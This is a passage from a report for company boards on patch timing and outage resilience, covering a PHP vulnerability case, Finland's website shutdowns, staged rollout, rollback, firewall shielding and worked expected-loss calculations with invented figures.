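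The average time from a fix's release to the first attack can be negative even when most attacks come after the fix. Suppose the times for five flaws are −60, −10, +5, +15 and +20 days. Three of the five attacks come after the fix, but the average is −6 days because attackers secretly used one flaw for two months before its fix. Such averages also leave out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked, so they don't show how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw.

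A negative time means that installing the fix on the first day may be too late. The fix stops new break-ins but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so staff also need to look for signs of one.

Companies seem to have less and less time to respond. Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, warned that autonomous tools were speeding up attacks, according to The New Finland's *AI-driven data breaches detected in Finland* (2026).

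### What happened with the PHP flaws

The best-documented recent case is PHP2Shell, a pair of PHP flaws linked to the NSA's outage. PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known. When an error interrupted a web request, PHP mishandled data in memory, which let attackers run commands without logging in. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, said even a site that only displayed "Hello World" could be vulnerable (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*).

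The vulnerable code was more than a decade old. AI helped researchers find the flaws and work out how to exploit them. Wiz said one researcher had done in a week what would once have taken an expert team months. OpenAI led a group that spent two months privately preparing fixes and protections, but details leaked before the planned announcement.

| Date in October | Event | Days from the fix |
|---|---|---|
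| 17 | First recorded attempts to use the flaws | −4 |
| 20 | The PHP project announces that a fix is coming | −1 |
| 21 | PHP releases the fix | 0 |
| 24 | First confirmed success, on decoy servers | +3 |
| 26 | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists both flaws as exploited | +5 |
| 29 | CISA's deadline for federal civilian agencies to install the fix | +8 |

Exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws began either four days before the patches or three days after, depending on the source. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the earlier date, when the first attempts were made, and *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) gives the later one. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, according to *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026), so a board that hears that attackers are "exploiting" a flaw should ask whether any of them have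 got in.

The confirmed success came from three decoy servers that Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, ran to attract attackers. On 24 October the servers recorded 35 commands that intruders had managed to run. Karimi warned that his setup favoured the attack, so the result doesn't show how often it would work elsewhere. Dream, an Israeli security company, separately claimed that a chain of attacks had taken full control of 25 servers, some with links to the US government.

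Other warnings were premature. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Jones (2026) noted in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security industry was under scrutiny because earlier threats had been slow to materialise. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the mass break-ins many feared did not seem to have happened by 27 October.

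Most owners did not install the fix in the first six days. The research company Censys counted 42 million PHP services on the internet, of which just over 10 million had been patched by then. Even if attackers had broken into 32,000 of the other 32 million, which would have been a disaster, an average unpatched service would have had only a 0.1% chance of being broken into. The chance was probably much higher for a bank or a ministry than for an abandoned blog.

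Attack code was already circulating on 21 October. The NSA (2026) told organisations that couldn't patch immediately to take the system offline, and the FBI gave similar advice. According to Rijo (2026), CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, only suggested that organisations consider cutting internet-facing applications off from public networks. CERT-EU's advice is more practical for many companies because staff may be able to keep using an application that outsiders can't reach.

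Some site owners could not simply install the standard fix. PHP no longer regularly updates versions 8.1 and older, although its security team supplied limited fixes for three of them. Greig reports that experts are concerned that millions of sites run versions so old that their owners probably can't update them. These owners have to replace the software, shield it or accept the risk, so how fast they patch matters less than their technical debt.

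### Why Finland switched off websites that still worked

Valtori, the Finnish government's IT centre, began taking public websites down early in the afternoon of 21 October as a precaution against the PHP flaws. Its director general, Hannu Naumanen, said shortly after 1 p.m. that the shutdown had begun, and the National Land Survey's site was already offline, according to Demokraatti's *Valtori* (2026). Nasz Dziennik's *Finlandia* (2026) reported that Valtori had detected no attempts to use the flaws and expected a fix at 5 p.m. PHP released the fix at 4:30 p.m. Finnish time.

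No fix existed yet that afternoon, so Valtori had to either leave the sites exposed for a few hours or close them. Closing them for an afternoon seems reasonable when the systems behind them may hold citizens' records. It also let Valtori choose when the disruption began and tell visitors why.

Reopening the sites took longer than closing them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that full restoration might take several weeks, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Цифровой блэкаут в Финляндии* (2026). If that is right, the decision to close them caused much more disruption than one lost afternoon. Before closing a service, an organisation should know who will patch and check each site, and which sites will reopen first.

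Governments elsewhere in Europe did the same, according to Helsinki Times' *AI-discovered security flaws trigger website shutdowns worldwide* (2026). A company can prepare for such a shutdown with the fallbacks it would use for an accidental outage, such as taking orders by telephone while its order website is closed.

### How staged rollout works

Staged rollout is a compromise between installing a fix everywhere at once and waiting for other companies to test it. A company with 400 servers might proceed like this:

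1. On day one, it installs the fix on four servers. They should include every type of hardware and carry real traffic.
2. Staff compare errors, response times and memory use on those servers with the rest, through at least one busy period.
3. If nothing is wrong, the company extends the fix to 40 servers on day two, 200 on day three and all 400 on day four.
4. If a measurement crosses a limit set in advance, the rollout stops.

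If a company installs a fix in stages, starting with 1% of its servers, a bad fix that causes trouble immediately affects only that 1%. But small early stages can easily miss a rare fault. If the fault freezes one server in 200 each day, the chance of seeing it is about 2% on day one, 18% on day two and 63% on day three.

Installing updates in stages also can't reveal faults that depend on later changes. Smith described Microsoft's outage as a "perfect storm" in which a four-month-old update interacted with a newer one and a shift in traffic. Installing the July update more slowly would not have revealed its conflict with software that arrived later.

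Installing a fix in stages leaves the last servers exposed while the company tests the fix on the first ones, and an attacker may need only one exposed server. If the company had started on 21 October, half its servers would have received the PHP fix on 24 October, the day intruders first got into Karimi's decoys. For a flaw like that, the company could shorten each stage to an hour or two and start with the servers that face the internet. It would learn less from each stage but could finish the same day.

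### How automatic rollback works

Automatic rollback restores the previous version of the software when a fix causes trouble. Before installing the fix, the company saves the old version and records normal error rates and response times. Monitoring software then compares performance after installation with those records. If errors stay above, say, twice their normal rate for five minutes, it restores the old version and alerts an engineer.

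Rolling back to the old version brings back the security flaw, so the company needs some other protection until it has a better fix. A rollback can also fail if the new version has changed stored data into a form that the old one can't read. If a server doesn't restart, as happened at the NSA, its rollback software may not run, and someone then needs to repair the server from outside or by hand.

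Old changes are also hard to undo, as Microsoft found with its July code. The company has since started an internal programme called Code Red, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site citing a memo seen by Reuters. After an outage of almost a full day, the programme has the ambitious aim of cutting global recovery time to under an hour, partly by using AI agents to speed up diagnosis.

### How temporary shielding works

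Shielding makes a flaw harder to reach while the flawed software keeps running. For a website, the usual tool is a web application firewall, which inspects each request before it reaches the server. Staff add a rule that describes the attack and first set the firewall to record matching requests without blocking them. They check that the rule isn't catching real customers, then turn on blocking and send a harmless test attack to confirm that the rule works. In an emergency, they may have to skip the recording step and accept that the rule will block some customers. After installing the fix, they remove the rule.

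CISA said that such firewalls may in some cases give some temporary protection against the PHP attacks. Its caution is justified because attackers can rewrite a request so it no longer matches the rule, or may find a route to the server that bypasses the firewall. Staff may also relax once the rule is in place and forget to install the fix, so the rule needs an expiry date and an owner.

The company can also limit access to its own staff or switch off the vulnerable feature. CERT-EU listed more than a dozen temporary measures for PHP, but none of them protects a copy that the company doesn't know it has. The security company Huntress advised organisations to look for PHP inside suppliers' products and Windows applications as well as on web servers. If a company needs four days to find every copy, the last one stays unprotected for at least that long, even if company policy sets a shorter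 deadline.

### A rule for deciding how long to wait

A company can compare the two risks in money. It should wait *d* days only if

*f* × *C* > *a* × *d* × *B*.

Waiting *d* days gives other companies time to find faults in a fix, which lowers the chance of installing a bad one by *f*. *C* is the cost of installing a bad fix, *a* is the daily chance that an attacker succeeds through the unfixed flaw, and *B* is the cost of that breach. The formula is a good approximation as long as *a* × *d* is below about 10%.

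In another example with invented numbers, the same food wholesaler runs its warehouse software on a server that people can't reach from the internet. A new fix has a 4% chance of stopping the software, which would cost $60,000 in missed deliveries. If the wholesaler waits a week while other companies try the fix, that chance falls to 1%. A breach would cost $500,000, but the daily chance of a successful attack is only 0.01% because an attacker would first have to get into the internal network.

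Waiting a week saves the wholesaler an expected $1,800 (3% × $60,000) and costs it an expected $350 (0.01% × 7 × $500,000), so it should wait. It can use the same method to compare other delays.

| Days waited | Remaining chance of a bad fix | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $600 | $50 | $550 |
| 3 | 2% | $1,200 | $150 | $1,050 |
| 7 | 1% | $1,800 | $350 | $1,450 |
| 14 | 0.9% | $1,860 | $700 | $1,160 |

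Waiting a week before installing a fix is the best of the four options. Other companies find most faults early, so waiting a second week adds almost no information, while the daily risk of attack stays the same.

The answer is different for the wholesaler's public order website, which runs on PHP and stores customers' details. A bad fix would close the site for a day and cost $20,000 in lost orders and extra staff time. If waiting a week again cuts the chance of a bad fix from 4% to 1%, the expected saving is $600. But anyone on the internet can attack the site, and attack code is circulating. If the daily chance of a $500,000 breach is 0.5%, the expected cost of a week's delay is 0.5% × 7 × $500,000 = $17,500. One day's delay costs $2,500, which is still more than the saving, so the wholesaler should install the fix at once.

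If there is no fix yet, the wholesaler can use the same numbers to decide whether to close the site. Closing costs $20,000 a day and avoids an average loss of $2,500, so the wholesaler should keep the site open behind a shield. Closing makes sense only if the daily chance of a breach is above 4%. The NSA's advice to go offline is therefore better suited to organisations that hold very sensitive data, or can easily do without the service for a day, than to shops with websites in general.

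### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows *a* precisely, so it helps to calculate the value at which the decision would change. For the warehouse server, waiting a week stops being worthwhile if the daily chance of a successful attack exceeds about 0.05%, five times the estimate. For the website, waiting a week is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.017%, which is implausible while attackers are trying the flaw all over the internet.

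The risk of an attack can also change during the wait. Publishing a fix helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and Arghire reports that mass activity against PHP began shortly after the fix came out. Suppose somebody publishes a working attack on day three, and the warehouse server's daily risk rises tenfold. Waiting the remaining four days would now cost $2,000 and bring only $600 in further benefit, so the wholesaler should install the fix then.

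Good recovery tools strengthen the case for installing fixes quickly. If the wholesaler could undo a bad warehouse fix in an hour, the damage might fall from $60,000 to $6,000. Waiting a week would then bring a benefit of $180 at a cost of $350, and the benefit of waiting a single day would barely exceed its cost. Spending on rollback can therefore protect the company from attackers as well as from bad fixes, because the company has less reason to delay security fixes.

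Companies can do this calculation once for each type of system and turn the results into standing rules, since none will do it for 1,100 flaws a month. The wholesaler might patch or shield public websites within 24 hours, patch internal servers within a week, and update a few laptops on the first day and the rest by the third. Someone should check CISA's list of exploited flaws every day and have the authority to shorten any of these delays without calling a meeting.

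## How a board can judge spending on outages that may never happen

Rollback tools, a second email system and staff time for rehearsals cost money every year, whether or not anything breaks. The board can't tell from an ordinary year whether that spending worked, because the year would look the same if the spending were useless and no supplier happened to fail.

### Trust the spending or demand a return?

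Goldstein tells directors to pay for prevention anyway: "You will not get a slide for the outage you avoided." His advice protects useful work from a board that approves only spending with visible results. But it doesn't help a board choose between purchases or decide when it has bought enough, and a vendor could use it to defend almost any product.

Demanding a measured return can lead a board to undervalue protection that was worth buying. Suppose a company buys protection against an outage that has a 10% chance of happening each year. There is a 59% chance that no such outage happens in five years, so a board that reviewed the purchase then would most likely find a return of zero, even if buying it had been the right decision.

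AI projects have an advantage over standby systems when the two compete for money. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) compares S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2025, excluding builders of AI such as Microsoft. Those that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%, and those that invested less fell 2% short. This may only mean that successful companies have more to spend on AI, but the figures are persuasive, and a technology chief who wants money for a standby system has no comparable ones to present.

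Many directors find protective spending hard to judge. In a spring 2025 survey by Gartner (2025), only 10% of non-executive directors expressed strong confidence in the value of their cybersecurity spending. *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk* (Recamara, 2026) reports a survey by Willis, an insurance broker. In 70% of organisations, cybersecurity was among the risks the board oversees, but only 46% of respondents felt their board understood whether the security spending worked. Both surveys concern security, but spending against accidental outages is probably no easier to judge.

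### How to calculate expected annual loss

Expected annual loss is the chance of an outage in a given year multiplied by what it would cost. A 10% chance of losing $40,000 gives an expected annual loss of $4,000. Protection is worth buying, on average, if it reduces the expected annual loss by more than it costs per year.

The food wholesaler from the earlier examples can test this on a second email system. All the figures are invented. The system costs $2,800 a year for the 20 people who handle urgent orders. With no fallback, an all-day email failure costs the wholesaler $40,000 in lost orders, wasted food and overtime. With the second system, the failure still costs $10,000, because some customers' email is down too. The system saves $30,000 per outage. If the chance of such an outage is 10% a year, that saving averages $3,000 a year, which is $200 more than the system costs.

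The second email system saves less if staff have already practised taking orders by telephone. Suppose the telephone plan alone cuts the cost of an outage to $15,000, and adding the second email system cuts it to $8,000. The system then averts only $7,000 per outage, or $700 a year.

| Yearly chance of an all-day failure | Net gain from second email, with no other fallback | Net gain from second email, with a telephone plan |
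|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$2,200 | −$2,660 |
| 5% | −$1,300 | −$2,450 |
| 10% | +$200 | −$2,100 |
| 20% | +$3,200 | −$1,400 |
| 40% | +$9,200 | $0 |

So the wholesaler should start with the cheapest protection and judge each further purchase by what it adds. If the telephone plan costs $800 a year in practice time and averts $25,000 per outage, it pays for itself if the chance of an outage in a given year is above 3.2%. Giving second email accounts to all 250 employees would cost $35,000 a year, which would be a bad purchase even if email failed for a day every year, unless the accounts also averted some other loss.

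### How much depends on a guess

If the wholesaler has no other fallback, the second email system breaks even when the yearly chance of an all-day email failure is about 9%. Nobody at the wholesaler can know whether the true chance is 5% or 15%. If it has had one such failure in ten years, the obvious estimate is 10%, but one event is so little evidence that the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure in 400 years to more than one every two years.

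Industry counts of outages don't help a board much. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, counts 10 to 20 high-profile outages a year worldwide, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *What Outages Teach About Organizational Resilience and Leadership*. A wholesaler can't work out from that figure how likely its own email is to fail.

The calculation is still useful if the board asks how likely an outage must be for the spending to break even. Directors can more easily discuss whether email is likely to fail for a day more than once in 11 years than estimate the exact probability. Asking for the break-even point also protects the board from a hopeful manager, who could otherwise raise a guess from 8% to 12% and turn a rejection into an approval without anyone noticing.

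Expected loss also doesn't show whether the company could survive an outage. A 1% chance each year of losing $2 million has the same expected annual loss as a certain loss of $20,000 a year. The wholesaler could pay $20,000 out of ordinary income, but losing $2 million might close the business. For losses that large, the board should decide how much the company could lose and still survive, and pay to keep the loss from an outage below that limit even if the protection costs more than it saves on average.

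Adding up suppliers one at a time can also understate the loss. Neely thinks failures now arrive in clusters, which "most continuity plans assume cannot happen". His evidence is a single bad fortnight, and some clusters are chance. Even so, if the wholesaler's email and telephones fail on the same day, it has no fallback and the outage costs $40,000 instead of $15,000.

### Why published downtime costs rarely fit

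The cost of an outage is easier to estimate than its probability, and managers often borrow a published figure. One widely circulated figure is $9,000 a minute, or $540,000 an hour. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributes it to the research firm Oxford Economics without giving the sample, sponsor or year. The same figure appears in a 2024 study that Oxford Economics did with Splunk, a monitoring company, based on a survey of 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies. The executives gave estimates, and Splunk benefits if downtime looks expensive.

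At that rate, the Microsoft outage, which lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, would have cost a company nearly $12.9 million. The wholesaler's hypothetical loss of $40,000 comes to about $28 a minute.

Even among large companies, the average loss can be far from what any company actually loses. If nine companies lose $1,000 a minute and one loses $81,000, the average is $9,000. An average for the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 has the same problem. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East puts the damage at about 8.5 million crashed Windows machines and more than $10 billion in losses, or roughly $1,200 a machine. Some of those machines would have been running a hospital or an airport desk, and others were probably spare laptops.

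A rate per minute also works only if every minute costs the same. The wholesaler stops taking orders at 4:30 p.m. If email fails at 11:20 a.m. and returns by 2 p.m., most customers order later, and the loss is small. If it returns at 5 p.m., the wholesaler loses the day's remaining orders. An outage on Saturday night might cost nothing.

The person in charge of the affected sales can usually give a better estimate of the loss than a survey. David Noël of Dynatrace, another monitoring company, recalled an airline whose digital ticketing failed. Its chief revenue officer was among those calling for updates, because each minute offline meant abandoned bookings. That officer could have told the board how many bookings the airline normally takes in an hour and how many customers come back the next day. The wholesaler can make the same estimate from its orders, then add the cost of overtime, refunds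 and wasted food. A debrief after a real outage, like the one Lockton planned for its board, is a good time to compare the estimate with the actual cost.

### Measures that need no forecast

A board can also check the company's readiness without predicting an outage. Critical activities here are those in tiers 1 and 2, which can stop for only minutes or hours.

| Measure | What the board asks for | How managers could game it | A check |
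|---|---|---|---|
| Critical activities rehearsed | The share that staff carried out without the usual system in the past year | Move hard activities to tier 3, or count a discussion as a rehearsal | A director picks an activity and watches |
| Recovery time achieved | How long staff took to resume each activity, beside its objective | Set generous objectives, or start the clock late | Start from the first user who could not work, and list every changed objective |
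| Failed changes | The share of changes that disrupted work or that staff had to undo | Add trivial changes to the total, or call a failure a "known issue" | Ask for the number of failures and the hours lost |
| Overdue fixes | Security fixes past the company's own deadline | Extend deadlines, or grant exceptions | List the exceptions, and the oldest fixes on systems that face the internet |
| Untested suppliers | Important suppliers whose loss staff have never rehearsed | Accept a certificate or questionnaire as a test | Ask what staff used instead, and for how long |

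Percentages are the easiest figures to manipulate. A team with ten failed changes out of 500 has a failure rate of 2%. If it starts logging 500 trivial changes as well, the rate falls to 1%, but customers still suffer the same ten disruptions. A team that installs 98% of 1,000 fixes on time misses the deadline on 20, and the percentage doesn't show whether those are on forgotten test machines or all on the public order website.

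PwC warns boards against judging AI adoption solely by activity, such as the number of users or sessions, and the same applies to outage rehearsals. A board learns more from the result of one rehearsal, such as whether the sales desk took 120 orders without email, than from knowing that the company held twelve in a year.

The list of untested suppliers probably needs the most attention, because ordinary reporting can hide how much the company depends on them. Sadowsky (2026), in *Boards were built for a vertical world. Risk has gone horizontal*, argues that boards receive simplified reports from each department, while many of the biggest risks lie in outside systems that the whole company depends on. Sales, finance and the warehouse might each report a moderate dependency on Microsoft, and no director would see that an outage there would stop all three at once. Listing the activities that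 depend on each supplier fixes this cheaply.

A first rehearsal ought to find faults. If the board treats a bad score as a failure, managers will choose easier rehearsals. The chief technology officer of Cloudera, a data software company, told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East: "If your culture punishes bad news, you do not eliminate risk". The board can more safely hold managers to account for faults that remain at the next rehearsal.

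### When uptime sets pay

When a bonus depends on uptime, the way uptime is defined affects the decisions executives make. A target of 99.9% allows 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year. A technology chief who has used eight of those hours by November has a reason to delay a security fix that might cause an outage until January. If the chief exceeds the allowance in February, the bonus is already lost and provides no incentive to prevent further downtime that year.

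Many uptime figures exclude maintenance, and Workday's closure in November formally put customers into maintenance mode. Under such a definition, much of an 18-hour outage might not count. A system can also pass its automatic checks while people wait minutes for a page. Digitalisation World's *When boards demand AI ROI, network resilience becomes a governance issue* points out that users can experience "availability" together with delays. Counting the hours in which staff or customers could not finish their work avoids both problems, though this takes more effort to collect.

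Luck is hard to remove from an uptime bonus. If a careful technology chief faces a 10% yearly chance of a day-long outage and a careless one faces 20%, the careless chief still collects the bonus in four years out of five, on average. An uptime bonus should therefore be a small part of pay, cover several years, and be used alongside measures of readiness.

### What surveys of directors found

Someone on the board has to understand these measures well enough to question them. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked roughly 600 directors of US public companies about their boards' expertise and their worries about AI.

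| What PwC asked | Directors who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which skills the board as a whole needs "to strengthen to provide more effective oversight" (up to three) | 594 | 71% chose AI |
| Which AI-related risks "most concern you from a board oversight perspective" (up to three) | 561 | 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property; 44% large investment without clear returns; 35% overreliance on AI outputs |
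| Whether fellow directors "should be replaced for the following reasons" (all that apply) | 299 who wanted at least one replaced | 39% chose insufficient expertise, up from 21% in 2025 |
| How important each criterion is when evaluating the next candidate | 586 to 595 | 81% rated fit with the board's culture very important; 27% said so of specialised expertise |

Demand for AI skills is strong, with AI drawing more than twice as many votes as the next skill in PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026). PwC's other August figures suggest that directors are only starting to use AI themselves, since 40% use it in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier.

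The 39% figure calls for more caution. PwC calls insufficient expertise the "primary reason" for wanting a colleague replaced, but directors could choose several reasons, so it may have been a minor complaint for some. PwC also asked only directors who already wanted somebody replaced, so those who named expertise make up about one in five of everyone surveyed. The low score for specialised expertise in recruitment is more informative because it suggests that many boards won't fill the gap they describe.

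The more than 200 directors of US companies whom BDO surveyed in June sounded more comfortable. Geller reports that 80% credited their board with "a clear governance framework" covering both the adoption of AI and the risk of cyberattacks, but nearly half thought board members needed cybersecurity expertise. The two answers are compatible, since a framework can settle which committee receives a report without giving its members the knowledge to challenge the report. The statement about frameworks also covered both AI and cybersecurity, so a director whose board was strong on cybersecurity and weak on AI could have answered either way. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that the biggest challenge the directors expected was keeping pace with AI and other new technology.

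Neither set of answers shows whether companies with expert directors have fewer or shorter outages. They record directors' opinions before November, and PwC and BDO both sell advice to companies that feel unprepared. The answer categories also fit the November outages poorly. A director who chose "cybersecurity, data privacy, or intellectual property risks" was probably thinking of theft or attack, while most of the November outages with a stated cause came from routine work. A new director who knows AI well might not know how long the company could take orders without email. Whoever runs the order desk might know, and the board can ask that person without recruiting a new director.
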